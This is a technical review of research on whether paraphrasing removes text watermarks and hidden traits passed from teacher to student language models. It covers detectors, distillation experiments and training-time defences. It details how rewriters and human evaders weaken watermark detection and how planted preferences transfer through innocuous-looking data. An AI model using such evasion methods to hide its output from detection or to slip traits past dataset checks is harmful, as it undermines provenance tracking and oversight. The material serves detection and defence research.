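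In the test, GPT-2 XL generated watermarked passages of 300 tokens, and DIPPER paraphrased each passage once. The team set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written texts. They counted a paraphrase as faithful if its automatic similarity score with the original was higher than the typical score between two human translations of the same paragraph.

| DIPPER setting | Passages detected | Faithful paraphrases |
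|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 100.0% | – |
| About 20% of words changed | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| About 40% changed | 85.8% | 98.4% |
| About 60% changed | 68.9% | 96.9% |
| About 60% changed, with reordering | 57.2% | 94.3% |

Detection fell by 43 percentage points across the table, but even the heaviest setting left more than half of the passages detectable. Faithfulness fell by about 6 points, so weakening a token-level signal removes little meaning, at least by this standard. The standard is fairly loose, though, because two translators can differ on details that would matter in a medical or legal answer.

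Rewriting the same text repeatedly also increases the strength of the paraphrasing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reports that two rounds of DIPPER brought detection below 50% in every setting tested. Human raters judged that 70% of the repeated paraphrases preserved the content well. Krishna and colleagues warn that the meaning drifts too far when a model keeps paraphrasing its own paraphrases.

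Newer results suggest that the later rounds remove relatively little. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) had Mistral-7B paraphrase watermarked 1,500-token passages by Llama-3-8B eight times in a row. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unwatermarked one, so 50% is chance. The ordinary z-score had an AUC of 74.2% after one round and 66.8% after eight. The choice of rewriter mattered more than the number of rounds, since a single round with Gemma-7B lowered the AUC to 56.5%, less than after eight rounds with Mistral. Gemma may have paraphrased more freely, so this doesn't show that it is the better rewriter for a dataset.

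A more detailed detector found much more of the watermark in the Mistral paraphrases, with an AUC of 96.1% after one round and 91.2% after eight. It scores short stretches of text separately and also measures how stable those scores are under further paraphrasing. Mansouri and colleagues explain that a rewriter changes some stretches heavily and leaves others almost intact, so averaging over the whole text hides the evidence in the intact ones. But they trained this detector to separate watermarked machine text from human text, so it may also have learned general differences between machine and human writing. Its AUCs are therefore probably an upper estimate of how detectable the watermark alone was.

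### A watermark in the model's weights

The green-list watermark is applied as a model chooses tokens and doesn't change its weights. In *WoE Wrote It?* (August 2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek put a watermark in the weights, where a trait from fine-tuning is also stored. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In each model, they trained three experts to favour a fixed, secret green list. The bias affects only the tokens that pass through those experts, much as a trait may affect only some of a teacher's choices.

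The detector runs a text back through the watermarked model to find where the three experts were active, then checks whether the tokens that follow are green more often than the original model would predict. Rewriting the text disturbs this test by replacing green tokens and changing which experts are active.

Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, paraphrased every test text. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of unwatermarked text, detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for the open model OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, scoring 0.63 on a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

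These detection rates make the removal look more complete than it was, because a moderate drop in scores can put many texts below the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for unwatermarked, watermarked and paraphrased text, the average score fell by about half for OLMoE and a third for DeepSeek. This rough estimate suggests that a single paraphrase left much of the signal in place. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts paraphrased the same way, so paraphrasing alone doesn't explain the remaining detections.

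Whether a signal survives rewriting also depends on how it was designed. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had AI agents invent and test watermarks. The best of 52 submissions withstood paraphrasing better than three established schemes, including Google's SynthID. Traits that a teacher model acquires by accident have not been selected to survive in this way, so modern watermarks may be harder to remove than most traits.

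A rewriter can also add a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studies a method in which a model paraphrases existing text piece by piece and watermarks its output. The new text keeps the original meaning but carries the rewriter's signal. Krishna and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, when a watermarked model paraphrases its own output, the paraphrases are watermarked too.

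### Watermarks in the meaning

Some designers put the watermark in the text's meaning, because a rewriter is supposed to preserve it. One such scheme, SemStamp, uses an embedding model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A hash of the previous sentence determines which part of the embedding space is marked green, and the scheme searches for a next sentence that falls in that part. A paraphrase of that sentence usually falls there too, even if it shares few words with the original.

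*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares SemStamp with several token-level watermarks and with a new sentence-level scheme it introduces. A small model, OPT-1.3B, wrote the watermarked texts from prompts in the Booksum dataset. Of the rewriters tested, Pegasus and Parrot paraphrase one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rewrite whole passages. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a threshold that flags 5% of human-written texts.

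| Watermark | Location of signal | No rewriting | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Tokens | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SynthID | Tokens | 100.0 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| SemStamp | Sentence meaning | 91.4 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| AliMark | Sentence meaning | 100.0 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 61.6 | 66.6 |

SemStamp survives sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing well but is much weaker against rewriters that split and merge sentences, as GPT-3.5 did in most of the 500 texts that Li and colleagues examined. Splitting a sentence changes the hash for the sentence after it, just as replacing "feeds" changed the green list for "on". AliMark avoids this problem by using a fixed secret string of bits instead of a hash of the previous sentence. The meaning of each sentence encodes the next eight bits, and the detector tries merging and splitting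 sentences to find the best match with the string.

The green-list results in this table need caution because the detector flagged fewer than 2% of the texts, when even a detector with no information should flag about 5%. The paraphrased texts therefore scored lower than ordinary human text, probably for reasons unrelated to the watermark. A fairer measure of any remaining watermark signal would compare them with unwatermarked machine text put through the same rewriter, as te Lintelo and colleagues did.

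An intermediate design keeps the signal in the tokens but chooses the green list from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words, so a paraphrase tends to produce similar lists. *OpenStamp* (2026) uses this approach and was easier to detect after paraphrasing than the schemes it was tested against. It did worse without the link to meaning. But the rewriter still replaces many of the green tokens. In the Booksum tests by Li and colleagues, the detector found SIR, an earlier scheme of this type, in fewer than 1% of OPT-1.3B's texts after rewriting and in 3% to 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

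The watermark most similar to a trait may be the one in *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which marks text by steering the model's activations. DIPPER weakened this mark less than it weakened the green-list watermark, and DIPPER had little effect when the model wrote freely. The study suggests the mark survives because it is spread over many tokens at a more abstract level. Blank and colleagues traced much of a planted preference to a steering vector, so paraphrasing may also leave part of such a preference in place. But the vector behind a trait may have much subtler effects than one strong enough to mark a single document, which probably also changes the document's content and tone.

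The same applies to a trait expressed in meaning, such as the owl-loving teacher's tendency to set stories at night. DIPPER could remove much of a token-level signal with little change in meaning, but removing the night settings would require different stories.

Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues shows how much content survives paraphrasing. They stored a model's past answers in a database and searched it for the closest match to each paraphrase. After DIPPER's heaviest rewriting, the best search method, which compared shared words, still identified 97.8% of GPT-2 XL's answers to long-form questions. A method that compared meanings identified 87.7%, and the watermark detector identified 55.8%. So even a heavy rewrite keeps many of the original's words, probably mostly names and topic words.

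### Small residues in large datasets

In a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues argue that the useful measure is how much text a detector needs. After GPT-3.5 or DIPPER had paraphrased watermarked text, the detector's AUC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 by about 600. They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning, with prizes for the best. The students removed more of the watermark than either model did, but it was still detectable after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

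The paper attributes this to reuse. Rewriters keep some phrases and long words from the original, and long words often contain several tokens, so some green tokens survive with their neighbours. If rewriting leaves tokens green more often than chance by a fraction ε, the number of tokens needed to reach a given z is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the threshold is 4. An excess of 10% (27.5% green tokens instead of 25%) takes 4,800 tokens to detect. An excess of 1% takes 480,000, far more than any single answer contains. But a dataset of 10,000 answers with 200 tokens each has 2 million tokens, enough to detect an excess of half a percent.

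After rewriting, the passage in the first example had a z of 2.1, which is weak evidence on its own because about one unwatermarked passage in 55 would score that high by chance. But a hundred such passages contain 20,000 tokens, of which about 11,500 are green instead of the expected 10,000, and their combined z is about 21. A dataset builder who tested the rewritten answers one at a time could therefore miss a watermark that is obvious in the dataset as a whole.

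Combining texts can also produce false alarms. A dataset about baking may contain "gives off" thousands of times, which could cause a false alarm if that is a green pair, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. Gloaguen and colleagues add that a particular key can cause false alarms by chance, for example if it favours a token as common as the full stop. Scoring unwatermarked text that has gone through the same rewriter would expose both problems.

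A dataset builder can't run this count for a trait. Training a student model on a small sample of the rewritten answers isn't an adequate substitute, because the results of Feng and colleagues on dataset size suggest that such a test could miss a remaining signal that matters in the full dataset.

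## Watermark experiments on students trained on rewritten text

A student trained on rewritten text might not learn a faint watermark left in it, or it might reproduce the watermark in everything it writes. Researchers have tested this by training students on watermarked text, both as the teacher wrote it and after paraphrasing.

### How a watermark passes into a student

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's preference for certain tokens, even though it never has the key. If the teacher chooses these "green" tokens unusually often after a certain word, the student learns to do the same. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, borrowing the term from earlier work on marked images. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned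 Llama-1-7B on them.

The preference for green tokens is much fainter in the student than in the teacher's text, and it appears mainly after contexts the student saw in training. The team therefore fed watermarked text into the student and checked at each position whether the student's own prediction was a green token. In one experiment, only 5% of the training text carried the watermark, and none of the test text came from the student's training data. The test still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning a student never exposed to the watermark would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

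Transfer depends strongly on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. In a test on 30,000 tokens of the student's output, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. The watermark was similarly easy to detect in the training text in all three cases. Longer contexts recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens are green after each one.

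Newer models also pass on watermarks. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solve mathematics problems under three watermarks, then trained a separate Qwen2.5-3B student on roughly 2,000 solutions for each. Each watermark was detectable in the student trained on it. The strongest test of the team's own watermark gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The students improved at mathematics about as much as a student trained on unwatermarked solutions.

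### Training on paraphrased data

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether paraphrasing the training data prevents this transfer. They wanted to know whether someone could copy a commercial model without leaving evidence, but their experiment also tests rewriting as a defence against hidden signals.

The teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, wrote 200,000 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics and code, using two kinds of watermark: the green-list watermark and SynthID, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. The green-list watermark made half the vocabulary green and gave green tokens a fairly strong bonus. SynthID draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament between them, with the key helping to decide each round. The team paraphrased the data with DIPPER, then trained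 two students, Llama-7b and the smaller Llama-3.2-1b, neither of which shares a base model with the teacher.

Each watermark came in three versions, labelled n = 1, 2 and 3. With n = 1, the watermark favours the same tokens everywhere. With n = 2, the favoured tokens depend on the preceding token, and with n = 3, on the two preceding tokens. To test a student, the team had it continue passages of web text, divided its output into samples of a fixed size and took the median p-value.

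For Llama-7b and the green-list watermark with n = 1, rewriting raised the median p-value at 3,000 tokens from 2.68 × 10⁻⁸¹ to 9.68 × 10⁻⁶. With n = 2, the p-value at 30,000 tokens rose from 8.26 × 10⁻⁷⁹ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. With n = 3, the p-value at a million tokens rose from 1.67 × 10⁻²³ to 0.86, so the watermark was no longer detectable.

### How much of the bias survives

P-values shrink extremely fast as a bias grows, so even a moderate reduction in the bias changes them enormously. A change of more than 70 orders of magnitude therefore does not by itself show that the watermark was almost completely removed. The z-score is a better measure because, for a fixed amount of text, it is proportional to the excess of green tokens. The paper reports only p-values, so the z-scores in this table are calculated from its medians, using the normal distribution that its green-list test assumes.

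| Student | n | Tokens per test | z, original data | z, rewritten data | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b | 1 | 3,000 | 19.1 | 4.3 | 22% |
| Llama-7b | 2 | 30,000 | 18.8 | 5.2 | 28% |
| Llama-7b | 3 | 1,000,000 | 9.9 | −1.1 | none |
| Llama-3.2-1b | 1 | 3,000 | 21.7 | 4.7 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1b | 2 | 30,000 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1b | 3 | 1,000,000 | 19.8 | 3.7 | 19% |

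In most of these settings, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the bias survived in the student. For Llama-7b with n = 1, the z-scores correspond to about 67% green tokens in the student's output after training on the original data and about 54% after training on the rewritten data, compared with 50% by chance. With n = 2, the share fell from about 55.4% to 51.5%.

A tester would need about 20 times as many tokens with n = 1, and 13 times as many with n = 2, to detect the remaining bias in Llama-7b as clearly as the original bias. In the "begin" and "start" example, the factor was 16 for a rewriter that keeps a quarter of the teacher's choices.

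If the residue is a steady bias, its z-score should grow with the square root of the number of tokens. With n = 1, the z-scores for Llama-7b after rewriting were 2.47, 3.49 and 4.27 at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The second and third values match the predictions scaled up from the first to within 0.01. With n = 2, the z-scores were 2.85, 4.21 and 5.19 at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, with the last two slightly above the predicted 4.03 and 4.94. If the same growth continued, a million tokens from the n = 1 student would give a z-score of about 78. A user who reads a few answers would not notice this bias, but the student would keep producing it.

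Rewriting removed less of the SynthID watermark than the p-values suggest. For Llama-7b with n = 1, the median p-value after rewriting was 0.81 at 3,000 tokens, which suggests no watermark. But unwatermarked text had a p-value of 0.999, when an accurate test should give about 0.5, so its score was about three standard errors too low. Rewriting reduced the student's score from 10.4 standard errors above this baseline to 2.2, so about a fifth of the watermark signal survived. The results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens give the same fraction. With n = 2, about a fifth also survived in both students. With n = 3, Llama-7b never picked up the watermark, while Llama-3.2-1b did and lost it completely after rewriting.

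These fractions are approximate for two reasons. First, Pan and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on unwatermarked text that DIPPER had paraphrased. With n = 1, words that DIPPER uses often could happen to be on the green list, which would increase the apparent residue, or on the red list, which would reduce it. Second, repeated phrases can distort the test. Sander and colleagues found that without strict removal of repeats, testing a student's own writing gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even for students that had not been trained on watermarked text. The n = 3 residue in Llama-3.2-1b is the least certain, because that student wrote poorly after training on paraphrased data and its writing may have been repetitive.

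It is also unclear why n = 1 and n = 2 gave such similar fractions, because a fixed list should survive paraphrasing better than one that depends on the preceding token. The bias a student learns may not be strictly proportional to the bias in its data. Pan and colleagues found that students learned the watermark mainly after common contexts, and hardly at all after those that made up less than about one in 20,000 contexts in the training data.

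When the team rewrote the text specifically to remove the watermark, neither student retained a detectable trace of it. This approach can't be used on an unknown trait, because nobody knows which token choices carry it.

### What rewriting costs the student

Paraphrasing also made the students worse. Pan and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, which scores a model's written answers out of 10, and with two multiple-choice tests. Llama-7b scored 2.64 on MT-Bench before training and between 3.86 and 4.24 after training on the watermarked data. Training on the paraphrased data instead gave scores between 2.90 and 3.40, which were 15% to 32% lower. The student still improved, but in most settings by less than half as much as it did without paraphrasing.

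Rewriting had mixed effects on multiple-choice results. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the effect ranged from a 1% gain to a 19% loss. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it ranged from a 1% gain to a 7% loss. A student can choose the right option without writing well, so these tests may miss damage to its prose.

Llama-3.2-1b did much worse. Its MT-Bench scores fell by 35% to 59%, to between 1.28 and 1.87. The untrained model had scored 2.78, so the training made its open-ended answers worse.

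Rewriting was slow as well. Paraphrasing the 200,000 pairs took 31.8 hours on eight high-end GPUs, while training Llama-7b took about one.

DIPPER may have caused much of the quality loss. That 2023 model learned from translated novels, whereas the teacher's dataset consisted of short answers that included calculations and code. DIPPER could easily damage a numbered list or a line of Python. Pan and colleagues argue more generally that any outside rewriter lowers the quality because the teacher is the best source of data available. That would be true of any rewriter weaker than the teacher, but a developer can choose a stronger one.

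The team also weakened the watermark without rewriting, by mixing data from several teachers with different random keys while keeping the total amount of data the same. As the number of teachers grew, the watermarks became harder to detect and the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same. Mixing might dilute a trait that only one teacher has, but it wouldn't dilute one they all share.

### A newer rewriter

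Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, repeated the experiment with more recent models. The teacher was the same DeepSeek model as in the *TextSeal* experiments, and the student was again Qwen2.5-3B. A Qwen model rewrote the teacher's mathematical reasoning under mild, moderate or aggressive instructions and left the final answers unchanged. They then discarded rewritten solutions that failed a quality filter and trained 20 students on each version, using a different watermark key for each student.

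Here, students trained on rewritten solutions correctly answered more than 77% of a set of school mathematics problems at every strength of rewriting, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the original solutions. They also did better than students trained on unwatermarked solutions, so the gain did not come from removing a harmful watermark. The rewriter may have made the teacher's reasoning clearer, or a Qwen student may learn more easily from text written by a Qwen model.

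This is good evidence that a rewriter doesn't have to damage a dataset, though the test was in some ways easier than the earlier study's. The final answers were protected, and the filter removed failed rewrites. The team also measured only mathematics, and a rewriter could keep the mathematics correct but make a student worse at conversation.

The team looked for the watermark in three ways. One test uses only the student's answers to new problems. It calculates how a clean model's weights would have to change to make those answers more probable, then checks whether that change is closer to the one produced by text with the true watermark key than to those produced by text with 999 decoy keys. The other two tests need access to the student itself. They check whether its predictions favour the watermark's tokens when it is given either the teacher's original solutions, in one test, or the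 rewritten solutions it trained on, in the other.

The table shows the percentage of students in which each test found the watermark, at a threshold that flags 5% of students by chance. In this version of the watermark, the favoured tokens depend on the three preceding tokens.

| Rewriting | New answers only | Predictions on original solutions | Predictions on rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
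| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 5 | 55 | 100 |
| Aggressive | 0 | 10 | 55 |

Mild rewriting did little to remove the watermark. After moderate rewriting, the watermark could not be detected from the student's answers alone, but it could still be detected every time from the student's predictions on its own training data. Chang and colleagues conclude that the watermark remains in the student's weights. A more cautious reading is that the student had memorised parts of the rewritten solutions that still contained some of the watermark. The team makes this point about a similar result elsewhere in the paper. Either way, moderate rewriting left part of the signal in the data, and only aggressive rewriting came close to removing it.

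Failing to detect the watermark in the student's new answers is also weak evidence that rewriting removed it. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues mixed watermarked and unwatermarked solutions, and this test did no better than chance when 10% or fewer were watermarked. The test could therefore miss a watermark that remains in a tenth of the solutions. A developer who checks for a trait by asking the student a few dozen questions would have the same problem.

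### How far a watermark resembles a trait

If traits behaved like watermarks, a single ordinary paraphrase would remove about three quarters or more of the signal, and a thorough one would remove nearly all of it. But traits differ from watermarks in several ways, some of which suggest that paraphrasing would remove more of the signal and others less.

Pan and colleagues took 1,000 passages that all ended with the word "the" and compared how training had changed the student's predictions for the next word. The watermark caused nearly the same change in every passage, because with n = 2 the green list depends only on the preceding token. The change caused by ordinary learning varied with the rest of the passage.

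A trait that makes a teacher use certain words more often everywhere would resemble the watermark, and rewriting should weaken it to a similar degree. But a faithful rewriter would keep a trait that affects which examples the teacher picks or how it frames an argument, because such a trait would resemble ordinary learning. The Qwen rewriter's success in keeping the mathematics intact would then be a concern, because it suggests the rewriter would keep this kind of trait too.

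Students also pick up watermarks and traits differently. Watermarks pass easily between unrelated models. Chang and colleagues trained 24 students, from six model families, on one teacher's solutions, and their test failed mostly on students that had not learned the mathematics. Any model can copy how often a teacher uses a token, but to acquire a trait from number lists, a student must also share the teacher's base model. A student with a quarter of the token bias might therefore have a quarter of the preference, or too little of it to change any of its answers.

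Other evidence suggests that a trait could need less surviving signal than a watermark. Students learn watermarks better when training can change more of the model. In a test by Sander and colleagues, full fine-tuning gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², while a memory-saving form of LoRA gave 10⁻¹¹. Chang and colleagues found the watermark in 16% of students trained at LoRA rank 16 and in all students trained at rank 512. Feng and colleagues found the opposite for the cat preference, which was strongest at rank 1 when the dataset was fairly small.

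A plausible reason is that a green-list watermark consists of thousands of unrelated preferences, with a different list for each context, so a student needs a lot of capacity to store them. A trait may instead be a simple rule of the kind Feng and colleagues describe. If so, a green pair that survives rewriting teaches the student only about that pair, while every surviving trace of a trait pushes it towards the same disposition. The fraction of a watermark that survives would then understate the risk from a trait.

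Students also reproduce a watermark mainly in text similar to their training data. Chang and colleagues tested students trained on mathematics with a watermark whose favoured tokens depended on one preceding token. At a threshold that flags 5% by chance, their text-only test detected the watermark in all of these students on similar mathematics problems, but in only 12% when they wrote code and 11% when they chatted. A watermark left in mathematical reasoning would have little effect elsewhere, unlike a leftover trait, which could affect answers on any subject.

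Some watermarks are closer to traits because they consist of behaviour instead of token choices. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a Llama teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained students from three other model families on those answers without the instruction. The students asked such questions at 45% to 89% of the teacher's rate, depending on the family. This disposition passes through the meaning of the text, and anyone can see the questions in the data, so it isn't subliminal learning. A faithful paraphrase of the answers would normally keep the questions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this. They used DIPPER to reword the users' prompts and had the teacher answer again, so the students still trained on the teacher's own words.

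## Trait experiments that reword only the prompts

Two studies of planted traits, by Schrodi and colleagues and by Yanagisawa and colleagues, also reworded prompts but kept the teacher's original answers word for word.

### Why the wording of a prompt could matter

The argument from shared starting weights guarantees that the first training step never pushes the student away from the teacher, but only if the student sees the prompt that the teacher answered. Suppose the teacher answered prompt x and the student trains on a reworded prompt x′. If f gives the starting model's outputs, the overlap between the student's first training step and the teacher's change δ is

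J(x′)δ · J(x)δ + J(x′)δ · (f(x) − f(x′))

When the prompts are identical, the second term is zero and the first is ‖J(x)δ‖², as before. When they differ, the first term depends on whether the trait shifts the model's outputs in similar ways under both wordings. The second term reflects how the model ordinarily responds to the change of wording, and could move the student towards or away from the teacher. A light rewording changes both terms little, so it should preserve most of the pull towards the teacher. A rewording that makes the model respond very differently could cancel or even reverse that pull.

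### Transfer depends on context

Schrodi and colleagues found weaker transfer with reworded task prompts. Gisler and colleagues describe this as a sign that subliminal learning is fragile when the student's context differs from the teacher's.

Experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also support the idea that context matters, though they varied the student's system prompt instead of the task prompt. A Qwen student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. It named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt and in 12.9% when tested without one, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. These figures are for LoRA rank 32, but the pattern was similar at most other ranks.

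The study also traced where the student stored the preference. Switching off the student's added weights at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect. When the student trained with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of each message. These tokens also appear in every test question, which explains how a trait can transfer even when the training and test prompts share no words.

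Changing the system prompt in both training and testing had large but inconsistent effects. At rank 8, telling the student that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, instead of Qwen, raised the wolf rate from 20.8% to 65.6% but cut the cat rate from 39.0% to 0.7%. The new prompt's direct effect on the answers may explain part of these changes, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that new wording will always weaken a trait.

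### Rewording the instructions around maths problems

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested prompt rewording as a defence on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each teacher had the same base model as its student and a system prompt to love a particular animal.

The teachers produced number sequences, with 7,500 examples for each student, and step-by-step reasoning for grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, with at most 1,024 examples. The team removed solutions with wrong answers and any text that explicitly mentioned the trait. To measure a trait, they calculated the probability that the student would begin its answer with the animal's name, averaged over 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" This can detect a small shift that would rarely show up in sampled answers.

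Every maths prompt originally ended with the same instruction to put the reasoning and the final number in separate tags. GPT-5 wrote 5,184 equivalent versions of this instruction, and the team replaced the instruction in each prompt with a randomly chosen one. The maths problems and the teacher's solutions stayed the same. For number sequences, the team replaced each request with another from the pool of 5.8 million it came from. They evaluated the defence only on maths.

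Students trained on the reworded maths data still acquired the trait in many combinations of model and animal. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, and its summary rescales them so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On this scale, a difference of one percentage point can look as large as a difference of fifty. The experiment shows that this rewording isn't a dependable defence, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much the rewording weakened transfer on average.

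The team also tried freezing some of the student's layers, because Schrodi and colleagues had found that early layers were important for transfer. This only partly reduced the trait, and freezing more layers made the student learn less maths.

### A penalty on early drift

Their preferred defence changes the training instead of the data. The student still learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, but it also pays a penalty when its token probabilities move away from those of the base model:

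loss = error on the teacher's answers + λ × divergence from the base model

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The penalty is strongest early because a 2025 workshop paper, *Liminal Training*, found that two small Qwen models acquired traits in a sharp spike during the first 10 to 20 training steps. The penalty is meant to limit how much the student changes during that period and then let it learn the task.

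The table shows the average percentage-point change from the untrained model in the maths experiments. The "neutral" column is for students whose teacher had no favourite animal.

| Model | Trait: neutral data | Trait: animal-loving teacher | Trait: with penalty | Maths score: animal-loving teacher | Maths score: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.12 | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
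| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.75 | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.01 | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.03 | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.04 | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Average | −0.17 | +3.32 | +0.85 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty cut the trait gain by about three quarters and reduced the maths improvement by less than one point, though Llama lost more than 7 points. Most of the average trait gain came from Gemma. The other four models showed little transfer, so any defence had little to prevent.

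The combination of Gemma and the wolf accounts for 40% of the total gain across all 40 combinations of model and animal. In this case, where transfer was strongest, the wolf's probability rose from 3.1% to 56.6% after ordinary training and to 23.2% with the penalty. The penalty cut the increase by more than half, to 20 points.

The penalty worked better on number sequences, where the average gain fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. After training on numbers from an eagle-loving teacher, Qwen2.5-3B gave the eagle a probability of 51.6% without the penalty and 0.5% with it. But the team had no measure of useful learning for number sequences, so the penalised students may simply have learned less from the teacher.

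In another experiment, a GPT-4.1 nano teacher solved the maths problems in French, and the student was the smallest Qwen model. After ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. The penalty kept this rate at its original 5.5%, much of which was language-detector error. With the penalty, the student's maths score rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% without it. The French is visible in the data, so this is evidence about controlling style rather than hidden signals.

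### Whether the penalty prevents a trait or delays it

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the same penalty on a small image classifier and found that it mostly delayed the trait. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights, but it saw only images of random noise and trained only to match three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. It still recognised digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

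With the penalty, accuracy was 49.0%. The student learned the trait more slowly at first, then faster as the penalty faded. Removing the part of each training step that pointed towards the trait kept accuracy at 10.1%, but calculating that part requires knowing the trait. This experiment shows that an early penalty can fail when training on the data keeps moving the student towards the trait after the penalty ends. It doesn't overturn the result for language models, because a tiny classifier that copies numerical outputs differs greatly from a language model that copies text.

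Yanagisawa and colleagues describe their main measure as an average over training checkpoints, but in the appendix captions they describe the same figures as end-of-training values. If the figures are averages, a method that only delayed the trait would score well.

Other ways of holding a student close to its starting point strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues penalised the size of the change in the student's weights. Without the penalty, a rank-256 student barely acquired a preference for cats from 10,000 number lists, but a well-chosen penalty made its preference at least about as strong as that of an unpenalised rank-8 student. In training on preference pairs, a stronger penalty on divergence from the original model also increased transfer.

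Feng and colleagues didn't test a penalty that fades during ordinary fine-tuning, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Limiting weight changes may favour simple rules, as Feng and colleagues suggest, while the fading penalty discourages the student from fitting the teacher's word choices at all during the first pass. This difference wouldn't explain the result for preference pairs, though. Yanagisawa and colleagues also used a single learning rate instead of tuning it for the strongest trait, which may have favoured the penalty.

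### Traits that move without a biased teacher

Small changes in these experiments are hard to interpret because training can shift a student's preferences even when the teacher has none. In the maths experiments, neutral data lowered Qwen2.5-3B's probability of naming the dog from 19.9% to 11.0%. Data from a dog-loving teacher lowered it further, to 2.1%, so the student moved away from its teacher's preference. Averaging over animals can hide such reversals. On number sequences, the average change for the smallest Qwen model was −0.2 points, but the dragon rose by 6.9 points and the cat fell by 8.0.

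Yanagisawa and colleagues found that traits with a higher starting probability fluctuated more during neutral training, with a correlation of 0.83 for maths and 0.87 for number sequences. In the maths experiments, a trait that started at 20% typically had a standard deviation about 1.5 points larger than one that started near zero. This difference was larger than the average trait gain in four of the five models.

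The source of the neutral data matters too. Training Qwen2.5-3B on numbers written by an unbiased copy of itself left its preference for dogs at about 20%, but training it on purely random numbers reduced that preference to 4.2%. A model learns little new from its own output, while unfamiliar data can disturb preferences unrelated to its content. Text from a rewriter is also unfamiliar to the student, so trait experiments that use a rewriter, like those on watermarks, need a control student trained on a neutral teacher's answers after the same rewriter has paraphrased them.

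### Why both studies can be right

A reduction in transfer is compatible with many students still acquiring the trait, especially since the studies reworded different parts of the prompt. Yanagisawa and colleagues changed only the formatting instruction, which contains no guidance on how to solve the problem. A student also predicts each token of a solution from the tokens before it. By the middle of a solution, those tokens include the original problem and half of the teacher's reasoning, so a new formatting instruction probably makes little difference to the student's next prediction.

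Varying the instruction could even help a trait appear in testing. A student may attach a trait to text that recurs throughout training. In the original data, that text could be the fixed formatting instruction, which is absent from the test questions about animals. With thousands of different instructions, the main recurring text is the system prompt and the formatting tokens, which also appear in the test questions. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the finding that a Qwen student stored its preference at the word "Qwen".

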